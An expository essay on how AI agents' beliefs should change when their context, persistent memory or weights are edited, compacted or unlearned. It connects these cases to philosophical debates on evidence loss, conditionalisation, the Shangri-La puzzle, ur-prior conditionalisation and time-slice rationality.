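# Belief updating in AI agents whose memory or context has been edited or unlearned

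## What an AI agent's evidence is and how it can be removed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, such as searching the web or running code, and uses the results to choose what to do next. The language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software picks tokens one after another to make a response. As it works, the agent reaches conclusions, such as which supplier is cheapest or which line of code causes a fault, and acts on them. The information behind those conclusions can later change, for example when a user deletes a chat, a company removes a person's data from a trained model, or the software around the agent shortens a conversation that has grown too long.

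Belief updating is the study of how opinions should change when evidence does. Most of its theory concerns gaining evidence, whereas editing leaves an agent with less evidence than it had before. Philosophers who write about human forgetting had studied this problem, called evidence loss, well before such agents existed.

### Weights, context and persistent memory

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in people and machines, divides a language model's information into parametric memory (weights), working memory (context) and explicit external memory (persistent memory).

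The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users of the company's Claude models, describes knowledge of facts as a side effect of learning to predict text. The model uses its weights to produce every response, so a fact stored there can affect any conversation with any user. But a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" has no separate entry in the weights and no label giving the documents it came from. To remove it, engineers have to change numbers that also serve other facts.

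The context is the text a model has in front of it for its next response. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and lists its contents as the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, documents, tool results and the model's own output. Software resends the entire context at every turn, and the model computes its response from that text and its weights. If someone deletes a line between two turns, the model works as though the line had never been there, except where later text repeats it or relies on it. Context size is limited, but the largest Claude windows hold a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

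Persistent memory is a store outside the model that keeps notes from one session to the next. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a version in which the store is a directory of files. The model requests an operation, such as creating or reading a file, and the developer's application carries it out. At the start of a later session, the model checks the directory and opens the files it needs. A stored note therefore affects a response only through the context, so a note that isn't retrieved has no effect, even though it is still on the disk. A bigger context window can't replace such a store because, as *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out, it provides no storage across sessions and no way to delete particular items or control access to them.

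Information that an agent receives usually spreads beyond the place where it first came in. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, trace a private fact from a raw conversation into a summary, a search index and a profile of the user. They add that an agent with a search tool may look the fact up again after someone has erased it everywhere else. The summary and the profile are examples of derived memory, meaning stored items that an agent or its software drew from other stored items. Ordinary products already have derived memory, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it.

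### Four ways to take evidence away

In a retraction, an agent learns that a piece of evidence no longer counts, but the text stays in its context. For example, a user planning a dinner tells an agent that one guest is allergic to nuts, then writes ten messages later that she was thinking of somebody else. The model has to give the first message no weight even though it still processes every word of it.

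Silent deletion removes evidence without leaving any sign of the removal in the context. If the same user goes into her settings and deletes a saved memory that she is vegetarian, her next conversation starts without it. Deletion can also leave a trace. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that replaces the oldest tool results in a long conversation with placeholder text, so the model can see that something is missing but no longer has the content.

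Replacement puts other text in place of the evidence. The memory tool's instructions include an example in which an edit changes "Favorite color: blue" to "Favorite color: green". (The same command with the new text left out deletes the old line.) The new line is presumably true, because people's tastes change, but a careless or dishonest edit could put a wrong account number into a note about a supplier's invoices. In both cases the agent later finds only the new line, with no sign of what it replaced.

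Compression into a summary, or compaction, is the most common of the four in long tasks. When a conversation nears the limit of the window, the application has the model summarise it and then continues from the summary alone. Anthropic tells users that details may be lost. If a traveller spends an afternoon comparing eleven hotels with an agent, the summary might keep "chose the hotel by the station, quiet and within budget" and lose the reviews that made it look quiet. The reviews would be lost because they were longer than the conclusion, without anyone having judged them wrong or chosen to remove them.

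Two of these operations have counterparts in a model's weights. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had not been in its training, which resembles silent deletion, and knowledge editing replaces one learned association with another. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish both from suppression, which blocks an output but may leave the underlying influence in place. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option is a form of suppression, since it makes future references rarer but leaves the original source unchanged. An agent that no longer mentions a fact may still reason from it, so suppression does not count as removing evidence. Xu, Du and colleagues add that even actually deleting a record does not by itself establish that its influence is gone from whatever depended on it.

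### Credence and conditionalisation

What an agent ought to believe after such an edit is often a matter of degree. Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* describes a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She bets her life on the brakes every day but would not bet it on fusion. If she reads about new difficulties in reactor design, she may still believe fusion is viable but be less sure of it. Recording only whether she believes each claim would miss both differences. Credence captures them by measuring degree of belief in a proposition on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

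The standard rule for changing credences is conditionalisation. On learning E, the new credence in any claim H should equal the old credence in H given E:

cr_new(H) = cr_old(H | E)

Here E must include everything the agent has just learned, and the right-hand side is the old credence that H and E are both true, divided by the old credence in E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the rule without a formula. The agent lowers its credence in every possibility that E rules out to zero, then multiplies its credences in the remaining ones by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Using a common factor preserves ratios. An agent that was twice as confident in one surviving possibility as in another remains so, since E is true in both and gives no reason to favour either.

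Conditionalising on E sets the credence in E to 1, and no later conditionalisation can lower it. The rule therefore gives an agent no way to lose E, and Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* lists evidence loss among the standing complaints against it.

### In what sense a model has beliefs

Whether any of this applies to a language model depends on what we count as its belief. One candidate is the pattern in its answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put 16 questions to each model about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, guessing hidden roles in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet. They then inferred a single number for each case from some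 of the answers and tested whether it predicted the others. It did for highly capable models, which scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95 on a measure of how often the predictions put cases in the right order. Weaker models scored much lower. In these settings, the highly capable models behaved much as we would expect if a credence guided their answers.

A second candidate, one step further inside the model, is the set of probabilities it assigns to its next token. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) propose measuring a model's credence in a claim by how probable assent is, relative to dissent, when the model is asked whether the claim is true.

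They are more demanding about the internal states that produce those probabilities. They argue that a belief is defective simply by being false, whereas a false imagining is not. The purpose of the internal states in a model that has only learned to predict text is prediction, and a false state that predicts well serves that purpose, so such a model has no beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth a purpose of those states, which may then count as beliefs.

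Hofweber and colleagues also argue that when engineers edit a model's weights, the change comes from outside and is not the model's response to reasons, so one can ask only whether the resulting beliefs fit together, not whether the change was rational. They doubt, too, that language models have evidence in the ordinary sense, because the models do not perceive anything. The argument is persuasive for weights but weaker for an agent that runs a test and takes in the output. That output depends on how the world is, and the agent's next step depends on the output, which is at least close to having evidence.

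Smolin and Wilder found that a model's inferred belief shifts meaningfully while it reasons about a case, so the belief of one running instance, with its own context, can differ from that of the base model. Editing the context changes the evidence available to that instance, while editing the weights affects every instance.

### Three draws from an urn

A small example makes the effect of an edit easy to calculate. An urn is either A, in which 70% of the balls are red, or B, in which 30% are red; the rest are black. A fair coin decided which urn it is, so the starting credence in A is 0.5. An agent draws three balls, recording each one's colour and putting it back before the next draw, and gets red, red, black.

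| Draw | Chance if the urn is A | Chance if the urn is B | Credence in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | – | 0.5 |
| red | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| red | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.845 |
| black | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Conditionalising on all three draws at once gives the same result:

cr(A | red, red, black) = (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.0735 / 0.105 = 0.7

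Each red ball multiplies the odds of A against B by 7/3 and each black ball multiplies them by 3/7, so a red and a black cancel, leaving one red. The rule therefore requires 0.7, and people tend to fall short of it. Edwards (2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, a reprint of work from the 1960s, reported that people revise their opinions in the right direction but too little, and need two to five observations to revise them as much as they should after one.

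If someone deletes the second draw from the record, the remaining red and black cancel and support a credence of only 0.5. If someone changes it from red to black, the record supports 0.3. A summary that reads "two reds and a black" loses the order of the draws, which is harmless because the order has no bearing on which urn it is. The vaguer summary "most of the balls were red", taken literally, also covers three reds, so an agent with no other evidence should move to 0.784.

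These figures all assume that the agent recalculates its credence from whatever evidence is left. Suppose instead that after the third draw it saved a note, "probably urn A, credence 0.7", and that the entry for the second draw later vanished. The surviving draws support 0.5, but the note still records 0.7. Some philosophers, the time-slice Bayesians, hold that a credence should depend only on one's current evidence, not on one's earlier beliefs. That seems to favour 0.5, unless the note is itself current evidence about the lost draw. Others would keep the 0.7, because the agent did draw a second red ball and losing a file entry changes nothing about the urn. The reason for the loss presumably matters too. The agent would have reason to distrust the 0.7 if the entry was removed because the colour had been misread, but not if it was lost because the disk was full. An agent that only finds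 the entry missing cannot tell which happened.

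## Why conditionalisation has no place for lost evidence

### Certainty is permanent

The reason an agent that conditionalises can never lose E lies in the arithmetic. On learning E, its credence in E becomes cr(E and E) / cr(E), which is 1, and its credence in not-E becomes 0. Suppose it later learns some other proposition, F. Its credence in E should now be

cr(E | F) = cr(E and F) / cr(F)

F is true either with E or with not-E, so cr(F) is the sum of cr(E and F) and cr(not-E and F). But cr(not-E and F) is 0, because cr(not-E) is 0 and a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. The numerator and denominator are therefore equal, and the credence in E is still 1. The same holds for anything the agent learns afterwards. If it learned not-E, the formula would divide by 0 and give no answer.

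Meacham uses a coin toss to show why this is a problem. You know that someone is about to toss a fair coin, so your credence in heads is 0.5. You see it land heads, and your credence rises to 1. Later you forget how it landed. It would be odd to stay certain of an outcome you can't remember, and a credence of about 0.5 looks right, but conditionalisation requires 1. You may notice that you have forgotten, which is new evidence, but conditionalising on it leaves your credence in heads at 1.

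Changing the definition of evidence doesn't help. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach identify a person's evidence with the strongest proposition in which she has credence 1, which means conditionalisation makes it irrational to lose evidence. David Lewis identifies it with the possibilities that fit her experiences and memories. Conditionalisation then allows her to forget, but as Meacham points out, it still requires her credence in heads to stay at 1.

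Avoiding certainty helps only a little. Richard Jeffrey generalised conditionalisation to cover experiences that leave some doubt, and Rescorla, in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, illustrates this with a vase seen in dim light. The glimpse gives you new credences that the vase is blue (E1), green (E2) or neither (E3), and you work out every other credence from those:

cr_new(H) = cr_old(H | E1) × cr_new(E1) + cr_old(H | E2) × cr_new(E2) + cr_old(H | E3) × cr_new(E3)

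Suppose you saw the coin in dim light and reached a credence of 0.99 in heads. Ordinary conditionalisation could return you to 0.5 only if you got new evidence that was 99 times as likely on tails as on heads, and a blank memory is presumably equally likely on both. Jeffrey's rule takes your new credences in heads and tails as input, so it allows a fall to 0.5 but can't determine whether 0.5 is correct. Like conditionalisation, it can't lower a credence of 1.

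### The road to Shangri-La

In the coin toss, your memory has failed you. Frank Arntzenius's *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003) describes a traveller who, he argues, should lose her certainty even though her memory works perfectly.

The traveller wants to enter Shangri-La, where the law admits only people who, once inside, no longer know which way they came. She and the guardians agree to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, she will take the road by the Mountains and keep her memories of the journey for good. If it lands tails, she will take the road by the Sea, and as she enters, the guardians will replace her memories of the journey with memories of the Mountains. She knows all of this from the start.

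The coin lands heads. Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, follows Arntzenius's reasoning through the three stages of the trip. Before the toss her credence in heads should be 1/2. On the road, with the mountains in view, it should be 1. Inside the gates it should go back to 1/2, because she would have memories of the Mountains whichever way the coin had landed:

cr(heads | Mountain memories) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

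Conditionalisation requires her credence to stay at 1, so Arntzenius concludes that a rational person can violate it. This traveller's memories are unaltered and accurate. She loses her certainty because of what the guardians would have done if the coin had landed tails, and Rescorla remarks that the mere threat of memory loss seems to be enough.

Arntzenius traces the problem to two histories merging into one experience. On the road, the traveller can tell the Mountain history from the Sea history by looking around. Inside the gates, both histories lead to the same experience, so she can't tell from it which history is hers, and the credence she had placed entirely on one spreads over both. Conditionalisation can't spread credence this way because it can't restore a possibility it has removed.

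The case is also a counterexample to the reflection principle, Bas van Fraassen's rule that your present credence should match the credence you expect to have later. The principle holds before the toss, when the traveller's credence in heads is 1/2. She expects it to be 1/2 inside the gates, and either 1 or 0 on the road with equal chances, which averages 1/2. The principle fails on the road, where she is certain of heads but knows her credence will be 1/2 by evening. Reflection would require her credence to be 1/2 even while she is looking at the mountains. Many philosophers already made an exception for people who expect to be irrational later, but if Arntzenius is right, this traveller expects to be rational, so the exception doesn't cover her.

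Van Fraassen tried to keep reflection by making the later opinion vague, which he represents by a set of probability functions rather than a single one. Bradley Monton's *Sleeping Beauty and the Forgetful Bayesian* (2002) explains how this works for something van Fraassen expects to forget. His future set will contain a function that gives the claim 0 and another that gives it 1, so his opinion will cover the whole range from 0 to 1. A more general reflection principle requires only that his present credence lie within the range of opinions he may come to have, so any present credence satisfies it. On this view the traveller should arrive in Shangri-La with no definite credence in heads. This satisfies reflection but violates conditionalisation, which would have preserved her earlier certainty.

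Arntzenius found this implausible. He replied that the traveller, on arrival, is in effectively the same position as someone who knows only that a fair coin decided the road, and that person's credence should be exactly 1/2. A companion who slept all the way would have a credence of 1/2 on arrival, and it's hard to see what relevant evidence the traveller now has that he lacks. Total vagueness is also very hard to escape. If a fairly reliable witness later tells the traveller that she came by the Mountains, she will conditionalise each function in her set on that report. Conditionalising never changes a credence of 0 or 1, so the functions that give heads those values will keep them, and her opinion will still range from 0 to 1 however many such witnesses she meets.

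### Ideal agents

One defence of conditionalisation is that it describes ideal agents, who never lose evidence. Meacham thinks this is a reasonable way to understand the rule, but that we may still want a rule for people who do forget. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, accepts the ideal and rejects Timothy Williamson's claim that forgetting is not irrational. He compares forgetting to working on a mathematical problem, since an ideally rational agent would never need to do either. It would already know the answer and never lose it. Both can be sensible for creatures with limited storage.

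This defence works for the coin toss but is harder to apply to Shangri-La, where the Mountain traveller forgets nothing. To exclude her, we would have to define an ideal agent as one who knows for certain that nobody could tamper with her memory. Conditionalisation would then not apply to someone who could have lost her evidence but happened to keep it.

### Whether only present evidence counts

Meacham's *Unravelling the Tangled Web* traces the verdict of 1/2 to internalism, roughly the view that whether you meet a standard of rationality depends only on mental states you now have access to. The traveller no longer has access to what she believed on the road, so an internalist won't let those beliefs constrain her. But any rule that links past and present beliefs uses the past ones as a constraint, so cases like Shangri-La can be constructed against every such rule. If two people had different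 earlier beliefs but are now in the same mental state, the rule may require them to have different credences, while an internalist has to require the same credences of both. Meacham doesn't say in that paper whether we should give up the rules or the intuition. In his later survey he credits the same argument to Schwarz, in *Changing minds in a changing world* (2012), and there the conclusion is that anyone who accepts such rules should reject the intuition.

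Meacham also works out what a version of conditionalisation for internalists would require. The traveller can't use her actual earlier credences, so she averages over the ones she might have had, weighted by how likely she now thinks each is. If she had come by the Mountains, her earlier credence in heads would have been 1, and if by the Sea, 0. Her present credence should therefore be

cr(heads) = cr(I was certain of heads) × 1 + cr(I was certain of tails) × 0

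But she was certain of heads exactly when the coin landed heads, so the equation reduces to cr(heads) = cr(heads), which any number satisfies. To get 1/2, she needs another principle, such as that credences should match known chances.

Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the intuition. In his talk *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, he distinguishes the claim that your beliefs should depend on the evidence you have now from the weaker claim that they should depend on the evidence you have now or had earlier. The two claims rarely have different implications in ordinary life. He has forgotten how he learned that carbon has atomic number 6, but he still feels inclined to judge that it does, and that inclination is present evidence that he once learned it. In Shangri-La such evidence is useless, because the traveller would feel sure of the Mountains whichever way she had come.

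Schwarz argues that she may stay certain anyway. Just before the gate, she is certain that she came by the Mountains and knows exactly what she will experience inside. When she goes in and has those experiences, she learns nothing new about the world, so she has no reason to change her mind about it. He agrees that she shouldn't trust her memories of the mountains, since she would have them either way. She should ignore them and keep the belief she already had. The talk claims only that keeping it is not irrational, but by 2025 he holds that people whose evidence deteriorates in comparable ways should keep their earlier beliefs.

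Schwarz supports the argument with two robots that collect tennis balls. Each has a register for the positions of balls and baskets. One robot, the Conservative, keeps an entry until it meets evidence against it. The other, the Cartesian, wipes the register at every instant and refills it from its sensors, so it loses track of a basket as soon as it turns away. The Conservative collects more balls, and Schwarz sees nothing irrational in how it does so. In a comment on the published talk, a reader objected that whatever is in the register now is surely present evidence. That would let the Conservative keep its entries, but if a stored belief is evidence for itself, a rule of following present evidence will rarely require anyone to give up a belief merely because its original grounds have gone.

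Following present evidence would also let people manufacture reassurance. Schwarz imagines someone with a lump in her neck that may be cancer or a harmless cyst. She has 100 copies of herself made with the same experiences and apparent memories, but in every copy the lump is a cyst. Her evidence no longer tells her whether she is the original. If she spreads her credence evenly over all 101 people, she becomes at least 99% confident that her lump is harmless, although nothing in her neck has changed. Schwarz considers the defence that she has lost information, which always leaves people worse off, and responds that nothing forces her to lose it, since she could simply go on believing that she is the original.

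For Schwarz, conditionalisation describes how one state of mind should develop into the next, and that process can go well or badly whether or not you can inspect its earlier stages. If you watch someone put two apples in an empty box and take one out, you should think that one is left, and that answer depends on your having kept the information about the two. The rule is less intuitive when the information is lost. In Schwarz's example, you learned yesterday that yew berries are poisonous and have since forgotten, and it seems odd to demand that your beliefs today respect a fact you can no longer recall. Brian Hedden makes the general case that being rational means believing sensibly given your perspective, which is made up of your present mental state. Schwarz thinks this objection misunderstands conditionalisation, which doesn't ask you to look up your old credences and adopt a revised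 copy of them.

He has persuaded few people. In the blog post *Dynamic rationality*, he reports that most philosophers don't seem to believe in any rules linking past and present beliefs. That makes it hard to explain how conditionalisation, which is such a rule, became orthodox.

### What the guardians erase

Schwarz's position is easier to accept for the Mountain traveller than for one who came by the Sea. In *What if I went by the Sea?* he distinguishes two things the guardians might do to the Sea traveller. If they replace only her images and feelings about the journey, she should ignore the replacements and remain confident that she came by the Sea, since she knew to expect them. If they also replace her credence, she enters certain that she came by the Mountains and, following the same policy, remains certain of it.

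The policy does badly in that case, because if the coin is biased nine to one towards tails, nine out of ten people who arrive certain of the Mountains came by the Sea. Schwarz concedes that the Cartesian policy, which would give the Mountains a credence of 0.1, seems to recover better. The gap is wider in a variant by the philosopher David Chalmers. When a traveller arrives by either road, the guardians toss another coin, and if it lands tails they swap her memories and beliefs for those of the other road. Both coins are biased nine to one towards tails. The chance of coming by the Sea and ending up with Mountain memories is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance of coming by the Mountains and keeping those memories is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Going by her memories alone, a traveller who remembers the Mountains should give them a credence of 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%. Schwarz's Mountain traveller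 remains certain of them and correctly infers that the other coin landed heads, but 81 times as many travellers are equally certain of the Mountains and wrong.

Which policy is best depends partly on when someone chooses it. Schwarz, in *Shangri La Variations*, supposes that passing through the gate wipes out a traveller's beliefs about her road, so that she will arrive with the same credence whichever way she came. She can choose that credence in advance and wants it to be as accurate as possible. We can measure its inaccuracy by its squared distance from the truth. If she chooses a credence x in heads before the toss, the expected inaccuracy is

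½(1 − x)² + ½x²

which is smallest at x = ½. If she chooses on the Mountain road, it is (1 − x)², which is smallest at x = 1. She knows before the toss that she will soon regret choosing ½. Schwarz suggests that an ideal agent would keep its knowledge of the road, while a rationally designed one would lose it, because we judge a design without assuming how the coin landed.

This brings him close to Arntzenius. Schwarz (2025), *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, has a case with a treasure in one of three chests, red, green or blue. You look in the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure on either day, someone puts you overnight into exactly the state you would be in had that chest been empty. Schwarz says that on Wednesday you should give each chest a credence of 1/3, whatever you saw. This applies even if you found both chests empty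 and nobody touched your memory, which puts you in much the same position as the Mountain traveller. He describes rules for people who can't avoid losing information as fallback norms. So when the erasure reaches beliefs themselves, he and Arntzenius recommend the same kind of drop in confidence but differ over whether it shows that conditionalisation is wrong. The two still disagree about the right credence when the guardians replace only images and feelings.

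### What causes the change

Rescorla argues that most statements of conditionalisation wrongly leave out what causes the credences to change. In the vase example, you start with credences of 1/4 for blue, 1/4 for green and 1/2 for neither. A glimpse in dim light makes you certain that the vase is blue or green, and 99% confident that it is green. Your credence both that the vase is green and that an unrelated fair coin landed heads should then be half of 0.99, or 0.495. A common version of the rule instead gives 1/4, because it has you conditionalise on the strongest claim you are now certain of, which is "blue or green". This is wrong because your new certainty did not cause all the other changes; the glimpse also shifted your credence from blue to green directly.

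Rescorla therefore restricts the rule to cases where every change in credence comes from the new certainty, which excludes forgetting. He takes an example from William Talbott, in which you are certain on 15 July 2015 that you had granola for breakfast, and a year later you have no idea. Memory loss lowered your credence, rather than a new certainty, so the rule doesn't apply and you haven't broken it. Rescorla adds that Meacham's own formulation, which requires people to conditionalise on all the evidence they have received in a given period, would leave you certain of the granola. He treats Shangri-La the same way. If the traveller's credence falls to 1/2, that is partly because of a loss of certainty, so conditionalisation doesn't apply.

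This protects the rule from the counterexamples, but it doesn't settle what the traveller should believe. Suppose one traveller walks through the gate, sees only what she expected and stays certain of heads, while another loses her certainty and lowers her credence in heads to 1/2. Neither has violated conditionalisation as Rescorla formulates it. He says that modelling memory loss, or the threat of it, would require further rules for updating.

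## Updating rules that allow evidence to be lost

### Starting again from present evidence

Several philosophers have proposed rules for what to believe after losing evidence. The most widely discussed is ur-prior conditionalisation, and Meacham traces versions of it back to the 1950s. It sets an agent's credence in any claim H by

cr(H) = up(H | present evidence)

The function up is the ur-prior, a prior held before any evidence is in, which encodes how to respond to any body of evidence. Present evidence is all the evidence the agent has now, so it excludes any the agent has lost.

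The rule differs from ordinary conditionalisation in two ways. It uses your present evidence instead of your cumulative evidence, which is everything you have ever learned, and it starts from the ur-prior instead of your previous credences. Both changes are necessary in the case where you saw the coin land heads and then forgot the result. If you used present evidence but started from your previous credences, your credence in heads would start at 1 and stay there. If you started from the ur-prior but used your cumulative evidence, that evidence would include heads, so your credence would return to 1. With both changes, your credence is up(heads | someone tossed a fair coin), which is 0.5.

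Brian Skyrms described a system of this kind in 1983. According to *Bayesianism and self-doubt* (Bradley 2020), it stores its original prior and a record of everything it has learned. Whenever it needs a credence, it calculates one afresh by conditionalising the prior on the record. If an entry disappears from the record, the next calculation leaves it out, and there is no old credence to correct.

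### What the ur-prior is

Meacham compares three accounts of what the ur-prior is. In the simplest, the ur-prior is the set of credences the agent began with. This works for the coin case, but not for a robot Meacham imagines, which starts up for the first time with evidence E already in its memory banks. Its initial credence in E is 1, so the rule still requires a credence of 1 in E after someone deletes the memory banks. The rule also doesn't constrain an agent that has always existed, because such an agent has no initial credences.

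On a functional reading, the rule requires only that there be some probability function which, conditionalised on the agent's evidence at any time, yields the agent's credences at that time. This function, the ur-prior, need not describe anything in the agent's mind. Your credence in heads can go from 0.5 to 1 and back to 0.5, but settling on 0.6 after forgetting violates the rule, because you would then have the same evidence as before the toss but a different credence. This reading assumes nothing that ordinary Bayesians don't already accept, and Meacham considers it strictly better than conditionalisation, provided that new agents start with no evidence. But if you responded wrongly to some evidence last year, there may be no function that fits your whole history, and then nothing you believe now can satisfy the rule. The rule also allows the robot to adopt almost any credence in E after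 the deletion, because countless functions give E a probability of 1 once E is in the evidence.

On Meacham's preferred reading, the ur-prior represents the agent's evidential standards, roughly what it now finds plausible apart from any evidence. These standards might be its dispositions to form beliefs, its opinions about what it ought to believe, or its intentions. Since only current standards matter, an agent that made a mistake last year can correct it today. But standards can change, and the rule doesn't specify when they should. Someone who came to find heads inherently likelier while forgetting the toss could end up with a credence of 0.8 in heads without breaking the rule. If standards are just dispositions, the rule amounts to advice to adopt whatever credences one is disposed to adopt.

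Meacham responds by adding further requirements, such as David Lewis's principle that credences should match known chances. An agent whose standards break these requirements must use the closest rational function instead. This rules out the 0.8, but it needs a measure of closeness, which Meacham leaves for others to supply. Meacham also shows that every way of stating the rule has a defect when two rational functions are equally close. The rule either lets the agent switch between them from day to day, picks one for no reason, or requires the agent to use the same one throughout its life, so that an agent that has failed to do so once can never comply again.

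### Generalized Conditionalization

Titelbaum's book *Quitting Certainties* does without an ur-prior and compares an agent's credences at two times. The rule works with certainty sets. Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, defines an agent's certainty set at a time as all the sentences in the model that have a credence of 1. He doesn't think people should really be certain of facts about the world, and treats these certainties as assumptions that keep the problem simple. Martin Smith, in a review of *Quitting Certainties*, states the new rule, Generalized Conditionalization, in a form equivalent to

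cr_later(H | certainties lost) = cr_earlier(H | certainties gained)

The lost certainties are the conjunction of all claims the agent was certain of only at the earlier time, and the gained certainties are the conjunction of those it is certain of only at the later time. The rule applies only if the agent gave the gained certainties a credence above 0 at the earlier time and gives the lost certainties a credence above 0 at the later time. If the agent has lost no certainties, the left-hand side is its later credence in H, and the rule becomes ordinary conditionalisation.

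To apply it to the coin, call the times before the toss, after you see the result and after you forget it t0, t1 and t2. Between t1 and t2 you lose the certainty that the coin landed heads and gain nothing relevant, so the rule requires

cr_2(heads | heads) = cr_1(heads)

Both sides equal 1 whatever your credence in heads is at t2, so this pair of times settles nothing. Between t0 and t2 you have neither gained nor lost a relevant certainty, so the rule requires

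cr_2(heads) = cr_0(heads) = 0.5

The answer therefore comes from comparing the time before you learned the result with the time after you forgot it. Simon D'Alfonso, in another review of *Quitting Certainties* (2014), reports that the same comparison gives 0.5 in Shangri-La. Meacham's robot had E from the start, so the rule determines only what it should believe if it regained E.

According to Alastair Wilson's review of *Quitting Certainties* (2014), the argument for the rule is that supposing a claim should affect your other credences in the same way as being certain of it. If you used to be certain of A and are now certain of B instead, then supposing B earlier and supposing A now both involve reasoning from A and B together, so your credence in H should be the same in both cases. An agent that takes all its credences from one ur-prior will obey the rule automatically, because both sides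 of the equation equal up(H | everything it was certain of at either time). Wilson adds that the two approaches give essentially the same results if any body of evidence permits only one set of credences.

Smith objects to Generalized Conditionalization on the grounds that people forget gradually. In his example, he rolls a die, sees a six and is certain of it. A year later he has forgotten the result, so his credence in a six is back at 1/6. The rule gives the right values at the beginning and end of the year. But as soon as he becomes slightly unsure of the six, it is no longer in his certainty set, and his credence must drop from 1 to 1/6 at once. His credence could stay high if he were still certain that he seems to remember a six, but the same drop would follow when he became slightly unsure of that too. It could decline smoothly only if he lost a long series of certainties one after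 another, and Smith finds it hard to believe that every small loss of confidence works this way.

Jeffrey's rule allows gradual changes but can't lower a credence of 1, and Smith knew of no framework that could do both. Bradley offers a version of his own rules that applies Jeffrey's formula to the credences someone had before learning E. If Smith's credence in the six has faded to 0.6, he can work out his other credences from that figure and his opinions before the roll. But he has to supply the 0.6 himself, so the formula doesn't determine how fast a memory should fade. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, instead removes a certainty by conditionalising on something that previously had probability zero. That helps with evidence against a certainty, but someone who has merely forgotten has no such evidence.

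### Returning to earlier credences

An agent may also keep its evidence but lose confidence in its ability to reason from it. Bradley argues that an agent should respond to both losses in the same way, by returning to the credences it had before. He adapts a case from David Christensen. On Saturday a scientist thinks that an experimental result, E, would strongly support a hypothesis, G. On Sunday he learns E and becomes confident of G. On Monday he learns that he has taken a drug that makes his inferences from E unreliable, and he can't rely on his memory of what he concluded earlier. The drug hasn't actually affected him, but he doesn't know that.

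Conditionalisation would leave him confident of G, because a drug in his system has no bearing on whether E supports G. Bradley thinks he should fall back to Saturday's credence in G, just as he should if he had forgotten E:

| | Saturday | Sunday | Monday, if he forgets E | Monday, if he doubts his reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in E | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Credence in G given E | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
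| Credence in G | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On this view, evidence you can't draw conclusions from is as useless as evidence you no longer have. Bradley also imagines a mathematician who gives Fermat's Last Theorem a credence of 0.5 and then spends a day proving it. If she learns that something made her conclusions no better than chance all day, she should go back to 0.5. Partial doubt should weaken the effect of evidence without removing it. For example, if someone's credence in E rises from 0.6 to 1 but she is only 50% sure that she can reason from E, her credence in G should move as if her credence in E had risen only to 0.8.

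Miriam Schoenfield argues that the best rule to conform to would keep the scientist's credence at 0.9, but that he shouldn't plan to follow it, because he may fail to follow it correctly once he is impaired. Bradley accepts that someone who expects to deteriorate would maximise accuracy by fixing her credence where it is. But he wants a rule that can guide people who think they are impaired, and they can't be guided by an inference they don't trust. The proposed rule also violates the probability axioms when applied to mathematics. If G follows from E by logic alone, the credence in G given E should be 1, but the rule lowers it.

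Someone with a poor memory may also not recall her earlier credences. If only one prior is rational, she can work it out again, but Bradley admits that no one has a plausible theory of how to do that. If several priors are rational, she can average over those she might have had, much as the internalist traveller to Shangri-La did with her possible earlier credences. For example, if she thinks her prior for G was equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, she would settle on 0.5.

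### The time-slice view

Brian Hedden's rule, which he calls synchronic conditionalisation, assumes that there is a single rational prior. It requires your credences at any moment to equal that prior conditional on your total evidence at that moment. Your earlier beliefs matter only if you now have evidence about them.

Hedden's argument, as Meacham reports it, concerns personal identity. A rule that links your present credences to earlier ones requires a way to determine whose earlier credences count as yours. If two people with different opinions fused into one, conditionalisation wouldn't determine which set of opinions the resulting person should update. Hedden doubts that anyone will find a satisfactory account of what makes a later believer the same as an earlier one, so he rejects every rule that needs such an account. That includes ur-prior conditionalisation if the ur-prior is a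 person's initial credences or a function that fits her whole history, since both definitions depend on facts about one person over time. His objection doesn't apply to the version based on current evidential standards.

On the time-slice view, forgetting is blameless, but it is also hard to criticise people who get rid of evidence. Carr, in *Don't Stop Believing*, describes a man with strong opinions about whether capital punishment deters crime. He reads a study that counts against them, then unintentionally loses every trace of it from his mind and is as confident as ever. His opinions fit the evidence he has left, so the time-slice view counts him as perfectly rational, but Carr considers this a standard example of irrationality. Losing the study unintentionally doesn't excuse him, because people don't choose their cognitive biases either.

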